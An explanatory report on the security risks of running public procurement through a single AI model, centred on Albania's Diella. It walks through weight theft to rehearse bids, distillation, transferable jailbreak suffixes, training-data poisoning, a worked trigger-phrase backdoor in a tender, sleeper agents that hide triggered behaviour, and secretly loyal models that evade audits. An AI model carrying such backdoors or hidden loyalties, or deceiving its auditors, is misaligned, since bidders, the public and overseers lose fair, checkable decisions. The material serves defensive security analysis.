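# Security risks of running government decisions through a single AI system

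## How one AI system comes to decide for a government

Governments use artificial intelligence to sort and assess large numbers of cases, such as bids for public contracts, claims for benefits and ministries' budget requests. Many of the newer systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. A public body that once divided this work among hundreds of officials can now send all of it through one model. This is faster and applies a uniform standard, but it also means somebody could alter, read or halt every decision from a single place, which was not possible when hundreds of officials worked separately.

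Public procurement, in which a government buys construction work, goods and services from private companies, is the clearest example of this arrangement. Each decision has a price and gives the losing bidders a reason to complain.

### One tender, from bid to payment

Suppose a ministry wants new boilers for forty schools and expects to pay about €2 million. The ministry is the authority, meaning the public body that uses the AI system and is legally responsible for its decisions. Its officials write a specification (what the boilers must do), eligibility criteria (who may bid) and a price ceiling (the most the ministry will pay), perhaps from drafts the model produced. Suppliers then submit their bids.

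A company bids by uploading a price schedule, a technical description, certificates and signed declarations to a web portal. Software turns the files into plain text, then queries government registers to confirm that the company exists, has paid its taxes and has no convictions that would bar it. The software needs standing credentials for each register, in effect a login that works without a person typing it.

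Next the software assembles a request. The request begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every case. These might run to several pages and require the model to score technical quality from 0 to 100, apply eight listed criteria, treat a missing certificate as grounds for exclusion, and reply in a given format. The register results and the text of the bid follow. The software sends the request through the API, the interface that carries cases to the model and returns its answers. The model receives one long text, written partly by the authority and partly by a company that wants to win the contract.

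The other end usually belongs to the supplier, the company that trains the model, hosts it, or both. The model is a set of learned numbers called weights, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. The supplier's computers cut the request into short pieces, convert the pieces to numbers and run a very long calculation on them using the weights. This gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The computers pick one piece, add it to the end and repeat until the answer is complete. The same process produces a quality score of 77, a recipe or a poem. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, and changing the weights can change its answers.

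The weights and system prompt normally stay the same from one bid to the next, so the system applies a uniform standard. This also means that one change to either can affect every tender.

The authority's software now reads the score out of the answer and applies a formula. A common type gives the cheapest bid full marks for price, marks the others down in proportion, and weighs price against quality, say 60 to 40:

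total = 0.6 × 100 × (lowest price ÷ this bid's price) + 0.4 × quality score

Company A bids €1.9 million and the model gives it 70 for quality. Company B bids €2 million and gets 80. Quality counts for 40% of the total, so A gets 60 points for price and 28 for quality, a total of 88. B gets 57 and 32, a total of 89, and wins by one point. A quality score of 77 for B would look just as reasonable as 80, but it would reduce B's total to 87.8 and A would win. Any drop of more than 2.5 points in B's quality score would have the same result.

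Under the rule of human sign-off, an official must approve the output before it takes effect. The official opens the file, sees the ranking with the model's reasons, and signs. Losing bidders then have some time to appeal. Once that time is over, the ministry signs the contract, the company installs the boilers and sends invoices, and the treasury pays, often in stages over many months. The steps follow much the same order for a benefit claim or a budget request.

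The model can settle the outcome of a tender when it ranks the bids, but also earlier. It can write a specification that happens to fit one manufacturer's boiler, set a price ceiling just under a rival's costs, or reject a bid over a missing certificate. A system can therefore influence many outcomes without ever awarding a contract, which matters when interpreting what Albania has announced.

### Albania: what runs and what is still a plan

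Albania's system, Diella (Albanian for "sun"), began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of the new cabinet. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that the bot was to award all public tenders. A week later parliament watched a video of the avatar, a woman in traditional dress. In it, the avatar defended the appointment by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

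The appointment was more limited in law. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree's second article instead made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, so he is answerable if the system goes wrong.

The plan for tenders has changed more than once. By late 2025 it had narrowed to four tasks, listed in the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025): drafting the terms of reference, specifying who is eligible, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. The tasks did not include comparing bids with one another. A human procurement expert would review the recommendation at each stage.

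It was back by 17 November 2026, when Rama presented a centralised model in which a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, plans and runs purchases for ministries and others. According to his speech, as printed in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would oversee technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids. He also promised that companies would no longer have to collect certificates. Information about each business would pass through Diella from a virtual file, with more than 40 public registers available at a click. According to the government's summary, humans will still make the decisions.

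Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reported two further promises Rama made that day. A second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon take on a range of procurement processes, and losing bidders would be able to check the file by hand, page by page. A week earlier, in Paris, he had described the aim as public procurement entirely with AI, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. The two statements are consistent only if "entirely" still allows for an official's signature.

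None of this was yet in operation. In the same speech of 17 November, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has given a target of autumn "next year", apparently 2027, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The press has been less careful about the date. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from 7 October 2026, says the use of AI in procurement will start "within autumn", without giving a year.

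The part of Diella in operation is the chatbot, which has handled nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 official documents, according to DESIblitz, an online magazine whose account looks second-hand. But helping a citizen obtain a certificate is very different from evaluating a bid. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described Diella in February 2026 as technically still a chatbot, and quoted the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Six months later, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

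The procurement system and the chatbot may not be the same software. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the civil-society group European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) concluded from public information and enquiries that the state's IT agency would buy a different system for tenders. Brojka treats the ministerial announcements as political communication bordering on public relations. Rama used the name Diella throughout his later speech, so the name may cover several programs. If it does, the chatbot's record on e-Albania is poor evidence of how the tender system will behave.

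The legal basis is partly in place in Albania. Amendments made in 2024 to the country's procurement law allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions and purchasing, automatically freeze and unfreeze tenders when someone complains, and monitor contracts. As Brojka points out, the amendments permit these uses but specify little else. They do not settle how the authority should acquire or monitor such a system, or which institution is liable when it goes wrong. The national AI strategy was still a draft in May 2026.

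EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, found several indications that Diella uses OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, though no official document confirmed it. DESIblitz similarly reports that the IT agency and Microsoft fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT model, training it further on narrower material. If that is right, and if the tender system follows the same design, two American companies would jointly supply the AI used for Albanian public contracts.

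Control is also concentrated on the Albanian side. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella and, according to Shehu, also manages e-Albania, public databases, state IT systems and procurement processes. Much of the concentration therefore predates the AI. A model that can query 40 registers and assess bids would add a new way to use connections that one agency already manages.

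### How other governments concentrate their use

In the United States, the concentration has come mainly through purchasing. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, began the OneGov programme in April 2025 so that the government could negotiate as a single customer. That August, OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT for one dollar, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a shared platform for about three million military, civilian and contractor staff. The platform started with Gemini, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add models from other companies.

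These are general-purpose assistants. An official may use one to summarise a file or draft a letter, but neither arrangement requires a model to score every tender. A fault at one supplier could affect more offices than under the Albanian plan, though in most of them it would affect only a draft.

Procurement systems outside Albania tend to use AI for preparation or monitoring. Brojka cites a 2025 OECD mapping in which 54% of the AI models deployed in public procurement supported planning and other work before the tender, 31% the tendering itself and only 4% operational processes. Brazil's Alice looks for signs of fraud. The OECD's *AI in public procurement* describes Ukraine's ProZorro, which has a public analytics module with 49 dashboards that let businesses and civil society follow purchases. Albania's plan would add the risk that a faulty scoring tool produces a bad award, whereas a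 faulty monitoring tool may let one through.

### Who might attack, and what they can reach

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attacker may target. Secrecy (textbooks usually call it confidentiality) means that only people entitled to see bids, price ceilings and register entries can see them. Integrity means that the system gives the answers an unaltered model would give when following the authority's own instructions and using accurate records. Availability means that the system works when the authority needs it.

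A system can lose confidentiality, integrity or availability and keep the other two. If a company learns its rival's price the day before the deadline, the tender is spoiled even though every score may still be correct. An outage stops the work but reveals nothing. People notice an outage within minutes, but a loss of integrity is harder to notice because a skewed score looks like any other score.

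| Attacker | What it can reach | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder | Its own files, which go to the model as text; officials it can bribe | Integrity of the tenders it enters |
| Insider at the authority, its IT agency or a contractor | System prompt, software settings, register credentials, logs; the weights too, if the agency hosts the model | Integrity and secrecy |
| Criminal group | Stolen passwords, insiders it can pay or frighten, companies it controls that submit bids | Integrity and secrecy; availability, if it wants a ransom |
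| Foreign state | Networks of the authority and the supplier, given time; material that goes into training | Secrecy in ordinary times; integrity and availability in a crisis |
| Supplier | The weights, the hosting and the requests that pass through the API | All three |
| Supplier's government | The supplier itself, through legal orders to hand over data or end a service | Secrecy and availability |

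The categories overlap in practice. A criminal group that owns a construction firm is also a bidder, and if it frightens an administrator into helping, it has an insider's access as well. A supplier can also do harm without meaning to, since a faulty update or a failed data centre can have the same effect as an attack.

EUISS expected Diella's ministerial title to attract attackers and called the system a high-value target despite its limited autonomy. The institute was more concerned about the government systems and data behind the avatar than about the avatar itself. An attacker might use the assistant to reach government systems through internal APIs, or go after the data directly by using stolen credentials, deceiving staff, or prompt injection, which means planting text that steers a model.

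In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril worried that the people in charge of such a system could abuse it. Officials and companies that collude take a risk when they need a human evaluator's cooperation. A system that nobody can audit removes much of that risk, because someone with access to the code or the training data could favour a bidder and leave no trace. The IT agency disputes that the system is unauditable. DESIblitz quotes its director of AI, Enio Kaso, as saying that "everything is technically logged and monitored". Logging offers some reassurance about outsiders, but much less about insiders who can also reach the logs. Prosecutors already accuse senior officials of the same agency of rigging tenders, in an investigation that IntelliNews described as still open.

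### An invented authority, for the arithmetic

Albania's tender system has no record of awards to calculate with, so this example uses an invented authority. It awards 1,000 tenders a year, worth €2 million on average and €2 billion in total. Every bid goes through one model from one supplier, under one system prompt, and an official signs every award. Over 250 working days a year, the authority makes four awards a day, worth €8 million in total.

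The attackers in the table differ greatly in how much spending they could affect. A bidder who cheats in one tender affects €2 million on average. An insider who alters the system prompt and goes unnoticed for 21 working days affects 84 tenders worth €168 million. Most of those tenders might have gone to the same winner anyway, so the €168 million is the spending the insider could influence, not an estimate of the loss. A supplier could affect the whole €2 billion over a year, along with the decisions of every other authority that uses the same model.

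Tenders vary widely in value. A motorway and a batch of office chairs each count as one tender, and a few large contracts can account for much of the money. The average value therefore works well enough for estimating the damage from a fault that affects tenders at random, but it understates the damage an attacker can do by waiting for a large contract.

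## Theft of the model's weights

Someone who steals the weights gains a private copy to practise on. The theft itself changes no decision, because the authority's original system stays on the supplier's computers and goes on scoring bids. It may also go unnoticed. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* points out that a skilled attacker can get in, copy the file and get out without altering the original. The article draws on an interview with two people who co-wrote a security framework from RAND (2024), an American research organisation.

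### Rehearsing a bid

Company A lost the boiler tender by one point and would have won with a quality score above 72.5 instead of 70. With a copy of the model, the company could write several hundred versions of its technical description, all offering the same boiler, have the copy score each one, and submit the version with the highest score. The authority would receive one ordinary-looking bid and would have no log of the earlier scoring.

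Practice on a stolen copy also helps because the model's answers depend partly on chance. The same bid might get 69 on one run and 72 on the next. In a real tender, the model scores the company's bid only once, but with a copy the company can run each version of its bid fifty times and pick the one with the highest average.

In a similar example from SecurityWeek, a criminal with the weights of a bank's fraud-detection model could learn how the model detects fraud, and so how to get past it. A criminal trying to avoid a flag, like a bidder trying to earn marks, benefits from unlimited attempts that nobody else sees.

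Testing bids on a stolen model is cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A 15,000-word bid is about 20,000 tokens, so a thousand trials of a bid for a contract worth about €2 million would cost less than $100. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

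### Queries, a substitute or the exact weights

A bidder may not need to steal the weights if the authority uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, because it can open an account with the supplier and test its drafts there. The authority still has no log of these tests, but the supplier may have one, and the supplier can limit or close the account. An account is less useful if the authority uses a specially trained version, as Albania's IT agency reportedly does for Diella, because the public version may score bids somewhat differently.

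An incident in April 2026 shows how query access differs from stealing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They had access for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had not taken the weights, and if they had, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

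A bidder could also use a substitute that behaves like the original, such as one made by distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training another model on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that, according to three US agencies, six AI firms based in China had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, says that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the model trained on them. A bidder would want to reproduce only the way a model scores tenders, a much narrower task that might take fewer transcripts.

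A bidder who has the exact weights does not need to approximate the model and can search more efficiently for a higher-scoring draft. Software can work backwards through the model's calculation to estimate which change to each word would raise the score most. A bidder who sees only the model's answers can tell that one draft scores higher than another, but has to guess what to change next.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

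Different companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the models probably share some weak points. Researchers have often studied this with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text, many of them meaningless to a person, that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often such attacks carry over to other models. Suffixes tuned on Llama-2, whose weights are public, worked in 9% of attempts on Llama-2 itself, 15.5% on GPT-3.5, 17% on GPT-4 and 7.5% on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Attacks produced by another method, which needs only a model's answers, carried over in 7.5% to 9.5% of attempts. These are old models, but *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also found that attacks developed on open models carried over to leading commercial ones, though very unevenly between model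 families.

All of these experiments tested whether models could be made to do something forbidden. A bidder wants a few more points for a document that the authority asked for, which gives the model no grounds for refusal. Favourable wording may carry over more easily than a suffix does, but the experiments did not test this.

If the rates were similar, a substitute would still be much less useful than the real weights, because wording that works one time in six will usually fail in a given tender. But a company that enters 30 tenders a year could expect to gain from it in about five, and a failed attempt carries little risk if the text reads like normal sales prose. A string of nonsense is riskier because an official might notice it.

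### RAND's framework

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to describe how someone might steal a model's weights and what it would take to stop them. It listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, breaking the access controls, and going around them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including distillation), eavesdropping and other unusual ways into a network, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and people whom the attacker bribes, blackmails or places in a job.

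A company has to defend all of these routes, since many of them are enough on their own to reach the weights. Strict password rules, for example, don't stop a bribed engineer from stealing them.

RAND also sorted attackers by their resources into five classes, which it calls operational capacities, and matched each class with a security level that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures RAND lists |
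|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | More than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
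| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

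*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapts the framework to the techniques behind a model. It identifies 44 attack routes and notes that some insights can leak in a brief conversation. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Leaked techniques are less useful to a bidder, who would still have to train a model, than to a rival developer.

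### What the leading developers say about their own security

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new security measures to protect its weights against non-state attackers. In February 2026, it gave more detail on the limits of this protection. The company aims to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but does not claim to stop states that use new techniques or "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. One of its ten main controls requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. Another limits transfer speeds, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to spot.

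RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so by its own account Anthropic may fall slightly short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, gives a similar estimate, placing the leading companies broadly at level 3 and some of Anthropic's controls nearer to level 4. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two accounts of its story differ slightly. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives the rating as below level 3.

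*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no leading developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers. Theft may also become harder to prevent. Anthropic expects it to become more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder. Developers are also spreading their models over more data centres, some less secure than others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for certain more dangerous models, but the company does not promise to reach it alone. In October 2026 Anthropic set a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening its systems, and said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help more against altered weights than against theft.

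A local building firm bidding for a public contract is unlikely to steal the weights of a leading commercial model, but a foreign state might manage it. The state would probably want the model for other purposes, but it could then let a company it owns test a bid for a port or a motorway on the stolen copy at almost no extra cost.

### Who guards the weights

When an authority rents a model, the supplier guards the weights, often together with a cloud company. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depends partly on theirs. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate spies at Amazon or Google could steal Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employer's business. Anthropic includes corporate espionage among the threats it defends against.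 An authority can't easily judge who is right. It also might not hear of a theft unless its contract requires the supplier to report one.

A government cloud can make the system harder for outsiders to reach. Anthropic has a version of Claude for national security work that runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret material. Every user needs a security clearance and must work from an approved network. But in February 2026 Anthropic said that it did not monitor how people used this version. Unless it has since started to, it would be up to the government or the cloud operator to notice if a cleared user sent thousands of trial bids.

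If the authority hosts the model itself, its own IT staff have to protect the weights. Few public bodies can match the security budget of a leading AI developer, and their administrators may be easier for a local bidder to bribe. In Albania, AKSHI would presumably be responsible for protecting the weights, and prosecutors accuse senior officials at that agency of rigging tenders.

Theft matters much less with an open-weight model, because anyone can already download it. RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies once a developer has published the weights, although the authority must still protect its own copy from alteration. However, every bidder can then get a free copy to practise on. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say such models are helping China close the capability gap with the United States,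 so an authority might well choose one on merit.

An open model is in one respect fairer than a stolen one, because everyone can use it and not only the thief, although a large company with its own engineers will still get more out of it than a small heating firm. If the authority trains the open model further on its past tenders, the resulting weights are secret and worth stealing, but the public version remains a close substitute for them.

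### Can a thief manage without the system prompt?

A supplier might reply that stolen weights are of little use without the authority's system prompt and scoring rules. A model told to reward low running costs will rank boilers differently from one told to reward a long guarantee. RAND partly supports this argument. Its level 2 measures include private text that the operator adds before each user's input, which makes an attacker's rehearsals less accurate.

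But much of the missing information is usually public. Tender documents normally list the criteria and how much each one counts, because companies need this to prepare sensible bids. The bidder lacks only the exact wording of the prompt. It could write fifty plausible prompts from the published criteria and keep the bid that scores well under most of them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) offers indirect evidence that this could work. It describes a single suffix tuned to work across many different requests, but the experiments varied the requests and not the system prompt.

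A company can also use its past results. If it has bid ten times, it knows ten of its own scores, and can adjust its invented prompt until the copy gives roughly the same ones. Rama has promised losing bidders in Albania page-by-page access to the file, which would help with appeals but would also give companies more material for adjusting the prompt. A system prompt is also far easier to leak than the weights, because an official could photograph a few pages with a phone, while the weights of a leading model can fill terabytes.

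The reply is stronger for the parts of a tender that a thief cannot reproduce with a copy of the model. The thief cannot rehearse the register checks without the registers, and does not know what rivals will charge. In the boiler tender, wording could affect only the quality score, but that was enough to decide the winner.

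## Tampering with weights and training data

Altering a model's weights can change the score of every bid the system reads from then on, whereas copying them leaves the authority's own system unchanged. An attacker has several chances to alter them, because many parties handle a model before it evaluates its first tender. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of such a system into eight stages. An attacker has four main opportunities to change what the model has learned.

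| Point of attack | Who can reach it | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, mostly text from the public web | Anyone who can publish online | The planted text, if the developer kept a copy of what it collected |
| Fine-tuning data, such as the authority's past decisions | Officials, the IT agency, contractors who prepare the records | The training file and its edit history, if somebody kept them |
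| A checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from a public website | The person who uploaded it, and the makers of any model it builds on | An account name and a description, either of which may be false |
| The stored file that the system runs | Administrators, or anyone with their passwords | A file that differs from the original, and access logs, unless the intruder could edit them |

### Where an attacker can get in

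Pretraining is the first and longest part of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. They call the method "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot control which planted texts a developer will collect and keep.

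In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments planted under web pages are to end up in training data. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Some 72% of planted comments survived when software converted the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 comments in a training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comments. A program could do this, although the researchers only simulated the posting, and real sites may block it. They also suspect that smaller languages are easier to saturate, which could make Albanian an easier target than English.

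Fine-tuning on past decisions involves far less text and far fewer people. With five bids for each of its 1,000 tenders a year, the hypothetical authority would have 25,000 scored bids after five years, and an official with access to the archive could raise some of the scores before training begins. The records might also be corrupt already. If officials rigged past tenders for a favoured builder, the model will probably learn to score bids the same way, and an investigator who checks the training file against the archive will find no discrepancy.

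An authority that downloads an open-weight model depends on people it has never met. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced 109,211 models linked to applications on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that 42.8% of models rely on other models. They identified those other models largely from what uploaders chose to write. A downloaded file can also contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for such code, but that a behaviour learned in training is a different problem because it exists only in the weights.

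Finally, an administrator could replace the stored file with a version poisoned elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such swaps than about crude edits to the weights, which make the model noticeably worse. They do not expect financially motivated criminals to be leading attackers, since ransomware and theft pay better. But a model that steers €2 billion of contracts a year might be lucrative enough to attract them.

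### A backdoor in the boiler tender

Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's weights to bring its answers closer to those in the training examples. If someone edits the authority's records to inflate the scores of bids containing the phrase "in step with the school calendar", a model trained on those records will gradually learn to give such bids higher scores. This is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. No single weight contains the rule, so nobody can find it by reading the weights file.

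In the boiler tender, Company A scored 70 for quality and lost with a total of 88 points to the winner's 89. If its bid includes the phrase and the backdoor adds four points to its quality score, its total rises to 89.6 and it wins. To an official reading the bid, the phrase will look like an ordinary promise to work around school holidays.

Before using the model, the authority would probably test it on old bids that experts had scored. If none of 500 test bids contains the phrase, the altered model can do as well as a clean one. If one bid contains it, the average score rises by 0.008 points, which nobody would notice when the system's score for the same bid may vary by three points between runs. A permanent preference is easier to find. Banerjee and Aarne point out that evaluators can uncover a broad bias by asking about the same subject repeatedly. An authority could similarly swap the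 company names on identical bids.

Experiments confirm that accuracy tests can miss backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in their input. On standard tests of general ability, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command.

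### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then gibberish.

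The researchers then gave the models 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how far the trigger turned the continuation into nonsense. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the normal training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models harder to poison. The likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text.

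The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. An authority therefore can't rely on a large archive of honest decisions to offset the effect of the altered ones.

However, the behaviour in the pretraining experiment was very simple, and an official would notice at once if a bid evaluation turned into gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

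Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour a year later, and also put their models through the further training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. The file-path trigger also worked with paths the model had never seen in training. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, whereas a procurement model may score each bid only once.

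So ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed had almost no effect when the task was harder. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a training set. Even the estimate of 190,000 pages for 250 documents may be too low, because the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

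Neither experiment tried to move a score by a few points. The closest result comes from an earlier attack that Souly and colleagues describe, in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model called T5 treat chosen words and phrases negatively. A hundred records would be 0.4% of the invented authority's archive. A local bidder would probably find it far more practical to bribe someone who prepares those records than to poison the web.

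### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in their input. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the triggered behaviour, and training the models on inputs designed to provoke it could teach them to hide it. But the researchers had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so it remained unclear whether text that an outsider posted on the web could have such a lasting effect.

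Later evidence on whether poisoning survives clean training varies with what the attacker plants. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a backdoor survived three rounds of clean training, and its success rate was higher in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a plain preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, this raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned model's preference was 54%, less than three points above a clean model's, and larger models generally kept less of the effect.

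One plausible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data often brings out a general preference but almost never contains a rare trigger. If so, a company that floods the web with praise for its boilers will gain little, while the effect of a hidden trigger phrase may last. However, all of these models were small, and the experiments measured different things.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised method that removes backdoors more effectively by disturbing a model's internal calculations during training. The method does not require knowing the trigger. It worked on the models tested, but that does not guarantee it will work on others.

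### Secret loyalties

A backdoor with a trigger phrase helps whoever knows the phrase. An insider with access to training might go further and train a model to favour one person or faction whenever it can, and to hide this from everyone else. Researchers call this a secret loyalty. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of an institution could help a small group seize power.

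Like Kayser-Bril's worry about collusion, the argument depends on how few people would need to cooperate. If one model does the officials' work, the cooperation of a few engineers may be enough. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives at an AI company can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence the internal review. The head of a state IT agency that fine-tunes its own model might be in a similar position.

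*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) demonstrates a limited version of this kind of tampering. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not. Auditors who could only converse with the models did not find the loyalty unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they usually missed it.

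The loyalty was harder to plant than a simple backdoor. Its training set had about 60,000 conversations, while a comparison model needed fewer than 1,000 examples to learn to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence every time. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those in the training set. Nobody in these studies has built a model that looks for its own opportunities to help a faction across many kinds of work. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of this, but might be soon.

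A loyal procurement model would need much less ability, because it would only have to recognise a few company names and score those bids slightly higher. An authority could remove the names before the model reads the bids, but the model might still recognise a company from its past projects or writing style. Removing names would not stop a trigger phrase from working, because the bidder writes the phrase into the bid.

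### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short string that software calculates from the contents of a file. If someone changes even one weight, the hash will almost certainly be different. An authority that records the hash when it accepts a model can recalculate it every night to detect if someone has replaced or edited the file. But a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since acceptance, so this check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model.

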